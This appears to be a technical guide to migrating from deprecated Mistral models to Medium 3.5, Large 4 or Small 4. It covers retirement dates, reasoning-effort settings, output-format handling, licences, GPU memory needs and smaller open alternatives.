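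### Moving to Medium 3.5 in spring and summer 2026

The dates below come from ChangeRadar's *Mistral* (2026), a June copy of Mistral's deprecation table. The reasoning settings are starting points based on how the old models worked.

| Old model | Replacement | Reasoning effort to try first | Deprecated | Retirement date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium 3 and 3.1 | Medium 3.5 | "none" | 22 May | 31 August |
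| Magistral Medium 1.2 | Medium 3.5 | "high" | 22 May | 31 July |
| Devstral 2 | Medium 3.5 | "high" | 22 May | 31 July |
| Devstral Medium 1.0 | Medium 3.5 | "high" | 27 February | 31 May |
| Large 2.1 and Pixtral Large | Medium 3.5 | "none" | 27 February | 31 May |
| Magistral Small 1.2 | Small 4 | "high" | 30 April | 31 July |
| Small 3.2 | Small 4 | "none" | 30 April | 31 July |

*Mistral Model Migration*, a guide for users of a third-party programming kit, also recommends replacing Medium 3, Medium 3.1, Large 2.1 and Pixtral Large with Medium 3.5. It leaves the reasoning setting unspecified, which is equivalent to "none". EmpirioLabs' *Mistral Medium 3.1* confirms the 31 August cutoff for that model and warns that requests will fail afterwards.

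Users of Devstral Medium 1.0 had the least time to switch, with 32 days between Medium 3.5's release and their model's retirement date. Mistral had deprecated their model two months before Medium 3.5 came out, so it must have named Medium 3.5 as the replacement later. Users of Magistral Medium and Devstral 2 had 70 days from deprecation to retirement, and users of Medium 3 and 3.1 had 101.

### What to retest

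Medium 3.5 doesn't need Magistral's system prompt, which may interfere with the new model's reasoning setting, so it is best to test without it first. Applications written for Medium 3.1 may split long documents to fit its 128,000-token window. Medium 3.5 can take twice as much, and may give better answers when given the whole text.

A team can replay 50 past requests that should lead to a tool call, without running the tools, and compare the function name and every argument with the correct ones. Checking only the call's format would miss some errors. For example, if a refund tool expects cents and the model enters 50 for a €50 refund, the format is valid but the customer gets 50 cents.

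**Output format.** With reasoning on, Mistral's API returns a list instead of a string. This function accepts both and returns only the answer:

```python
def answer_text(content):
    if isinstance(content, str):
        return content
    return "".join(part.text for part in content if part.type == "text")
```

The application should still store the complete list, including the reasoning, for the next turn of the conversation.

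Longer answers cost more and may not fit a form or a chat window. A team should compare the median and longest answers from both models, and count how many answers stop at the output limit. A Devstral 2 user who switches to Medium 3.5 with reasoning set to "high" pays for a reasoning trace as well as a higher price per token.

### Large 4 and the deprecation of Medium 3.5

Mistral released Large 4's weights on 29 October, and its documentation marks Medium 3.5 as deprecated from 31 October. It deprecated Large 3 on the same day and named the same replacement. Its *Models Overview* then listed only Large 4, Small 4 and the much smaller Ministral 3 models as Mistral's own current general-purpose models. Large 4 has almost nine times as many parameters as Small 4, and the list had no Mistral model between them in size.

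Large 4 is a mixture of experts with about 1.05 trillion parameters. For each token, it uses four of its 128 experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, the company trained it from scratch on 3,800 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs, with data in more than 160 languages.

Sources put its active parameters at 49 or 52 billion, and both figures are correct. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) explains that the higher one includes the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, and the output layer, which turns such lists into token scores. Small 4 also has two figures. InformatiqueNews' *Mistral Small 4 unifie raisonnement, vision et code ouvert* gives 6 billion active parameters without these layers and 8 billion with them. Comparisons between models should use the same counting method for each.

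### When will Medium 3.5 retire?

Mistral's page for Medium 3.5 lists a deprecation date but no retirement date. The rule for generally available models is six months' notice, which would run until 30 April 2027.

Mistral has given less than six months' notice before. With the 101 days that Medium 3 got, Medium 3.5 would retire on 9 February 2027, and with the 70 days that Devstral 2 got, it would retire on 9 January. Those deprecations may predate the six-month rule, but the changelog also lists the document reader OCR 4.0 as deprecated on 29 September and retired the next day. Until Mistral publishes a date, the safest plan is to have a tested replacement ready by early January.

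Moving to Large 4 through the API takes more than a new model name:

1. Search the code and settings for every Mistral model name, including the ones that switch automatically. `mistral-medium-latest` covers only the Medium line, so it should not be expected to lead to Large 4.
2. Run a set of typical tasks on Medium 3.5 and save the answers. Mistral promises no silent updates to a deprecated model, so the results are a stable reference.
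3. Set the reasoning effort explicitly. A request without the setting gets no reasoning from Medium 3.5 but "high" from Large 4, which can make a simple chat application slow and expensive.
4. Check the output format. Large 4 always reasons, so applications that used Medium 3.5 with "none" and expected a plain string may need the function above.
5. Check the features. Mistral AI listed no support for Predicted Outputs on Large 4's preview page, whereas Medium 3.5 has it. The feature speeds up replies when the application can supply most of the expected text, as when editing a file.
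6. Compare "low" and "medium" with the saved answers, including the cost of each whole task, since Large 4's lower token prices don't guarantee a smaller bill.
7. Send a small share of real requests to the new model, then increase it. Keep the old model available as a fallback while it still works.
8. Set an alert for 404 errors. A harness that simply retries failed calls would keep calling a retired model without success.

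Mistral launched Large 4 as a public preview, and the policy allows a preview to replace a deprecated model. Teams should check whether Large 4 is still a preview before switching to it, because a preview can change without notice.

### Licence, context and memory

The two models suit different owners of hardware.

| | Medium 3.5 | Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Dense, 128 billion parameters | MoE, 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion active |
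| Context window | About 256,000 tokens | Up to 1 million tokens |
| Weights at 8 bits | 134 GB | Over 1 TB |
| Weights at 4 bits | 70 to 80 GB | About 610 GB |
| Reasoning effort | "none", "high" | "low", "medium", "high" |
| Separate licence needed | By companies above the revenue limit | By companies that sell access to the model |

LeMagIT's *Now Summit* gives Medium 3.5's revenue limit as $20 million a month. Devstral 2's licence has the same figure, so NVIDIA's figure of $20 million a year looks like a mistake.

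Large 4 has a new licence, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, which is also a modified MIT licence. According to menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*, companies may use the model commercially, modify it and build it into their own tools, but they need an agreement with Mistral to offer the model itself as a service. The article mentions no revenue limit.

This reverses the position of some users. A large bank that would have needed Mistral's permission to run Medium 3.5 can apparently run Large 4 internally without it. A small hosting company could sell copies of Medium 3.5, and probably access to it, but needs an agreement before it sells access to Large 4. A software firm whose product has a chat feature built on Large 4 falls between these cases and should ask Mistral in writing.

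Large 4's longer context window helps with large collections of documents. A file of 600,000 tokens would need at least three requests on Medium 3.5 but fits into one on Large 4. On a company's own server, the practical limit also depends on how much memory the weights leave free.

### Why four GPUs are no longer enough

A mixture of experts has to keep all its experts in memory, so Large 4's total size determines which hardware can run it. In the table below, 10% of the memory is again left free and a B200 counts as 180 GB.

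| GPUs | Usable memory | Left by Medium 3.5 at 8 bits | Left by Large 4 at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × H100 | 288 GB | 154 GB | Does not fit |
| 8 × H100 | 576 GB | 442 GB | Does not fit |
| 4 × B200 | 648 GB | 514 GB | 38 GB |
| 8 × H200 | 1,015 GB | 881 GB | 405 GB |

Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that Mistral specifies four B200 or B300 GPUs for the 4-bit version of Large 4. Medium 3.5 can also run on four GPUs, but they can be H100s, which are very different cards. All the examples on Large 4's model card use eight GPUs, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). At the Spheron prices quoted earlier, eight H200s would cost about $28,000 a month, four times as much as four H100s.

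Stronger compression helps only a little. The smallest file listed in Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) is 298 GB, just over the usable memory of four H100s. Lautier lists a 233 GB file that would fit, but it averages fewer than 2 bits per parameter, and Lautier found no public measurement of how much quality these files lose.

Large 4 can still be faster once it fits in memory. Spider's Web reports about 15 tokens per second for it on a Mac with an M3 Ultra chip and 512 GB of memory. Medium 3.5's theoretical limit on that chip is about 12 tokens per second at 4 bits without speculative decoding.

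### Smaller open models

Owners of four H100s have several alternatives. Except for Medium 3.5 and Large 4, the sizes below are estimates that assume one byte per parameter at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. Actual files are often somewhat larger.

| Model | Parameters, total and active | Weights | Left on four H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion, all active | 27 GB at 8 bits | 261 GB |
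| Small 4 | 119 billion, 6 billion active | 119 GB at 8 bits | 169 GB |
| Medium 3.5 | 128 billion, all active | 134 GB at 8 bits | 154 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 284 billion, 13 billion active | 142 GB at 4 bits | 146 GB |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion, 18 billion active | 160 GB at 4 bits | 128 GB |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion, 16 billion active | 276 GB at 4 bits | 12 GB |
| Large 4 | 1.05 trillion, 49 billion active | 610 GB at 4 bits | Does not fit |

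GLM-5.3 Flash is the most interesting of these for agents. Tom's Hardware listed it above the Large 4 preview on Artificial Analysis' index, though it has less than a third as many parameters. It also accepts images and has a million-token context window. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 leaves slightly more memory for conversations and has a plain MIT licence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fits, but leaves too little memory for serious use.

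A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model is a sensible first one to test for fixing bugs. Qwen3.6-27B did slightly better than Medium 3.5 in Vals AI's run, and Qwen3.8 27B did much better. A team should check the newer model's licence and download terms before planning around it.

Small 4 is the natural choice for organisations that want to stay with Mistral's models. It has an Apache 2.0 licence, and applications need few changes because it has the same "none" and "high" settings. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* recommends the 8-bit weights for accuracy and warns that the 4-bit version is weaker on long texts. The 8-bit weights fit on four H100s. But Small 4 scored well below Medium 3.5 at launch, so it suits extraction and simple chat better than difficult coding jobs.

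A smaller model from Mistral may fill the gap. Lautier reports that Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, promised a family of smaller models within a month, including one for laptops, but did not give their sizes. Mistral's model list from mid-November did not include them.

API customers can try the Chinese models without their own GPUs. Mistral AI has offered GLM-5.3 Flash since 22 October at $0.15 per million input tokens, $0.03 for cached input and $0.50 for output. The coding job used in the cost comparisons would cost $0.32 without caching, compared with $3.30 on Medium 3.5. But Mistral gives only a month's notice before it retires other companies' models. It deprecated GLM 5.2 on 29 September and set its retirement for 31 October.

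Stock also questioned whether companies can trust Chinese open models. Interviewed by Nolan (2026) for *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, he warned of future export controls and of models altered to leak a company's secrets. He was promoting a competing product, and export controls could not disable weights that companies had already downloaded. Leaks are a reasonable concern for any agent with internet access, whoever made its model. Organisations that exclude Chinese models for these reasons can choose Small 4, buy larger hardware for Large 4, or keep running Medium 3.5.

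### What deprecation does not change

Mistral's deprecation applies to its API. Downloaded weights keep working, and permission to use them should not expire if the licence follows Devstral 2's. Other hosts, such as Microsoft and Scaleway, decide for themselves how long to offer the model.

This permanence has practical value. Nolan reports that in June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks. Nobody can cut off access this way when a company runs the model on its own server.

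The company does become responsible for its upkeep. Mistral corrected the faulty context setting two days after launch, but users should not count on further corrections to a model it has replaced. New versions of vLLM or SGLang may also stop loading the model correctly. It is worth keeping a copy of the weights, the corrected `config.json` and a container with working software versions, and testing that the copy starts on a spare machine.

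Fine-tuned versions of Medium 3.5 keep working too, but their changes can't be transferred to Large 4 because the two models have different architectures. The training data and tests are worth keeping, because the company can use them to fine-tune another model later.

Companies that host Medium 3.5 should also test it through Mistral's API while the API still offers the model, using checks such as the hidden-fact test, some tool calls and a few image questions. They should save the requests, settings and answers. After Mistral retires the model from its API, they can compare their own server's answers with the saved ones to help tell whether a fault comes from the model or the server.
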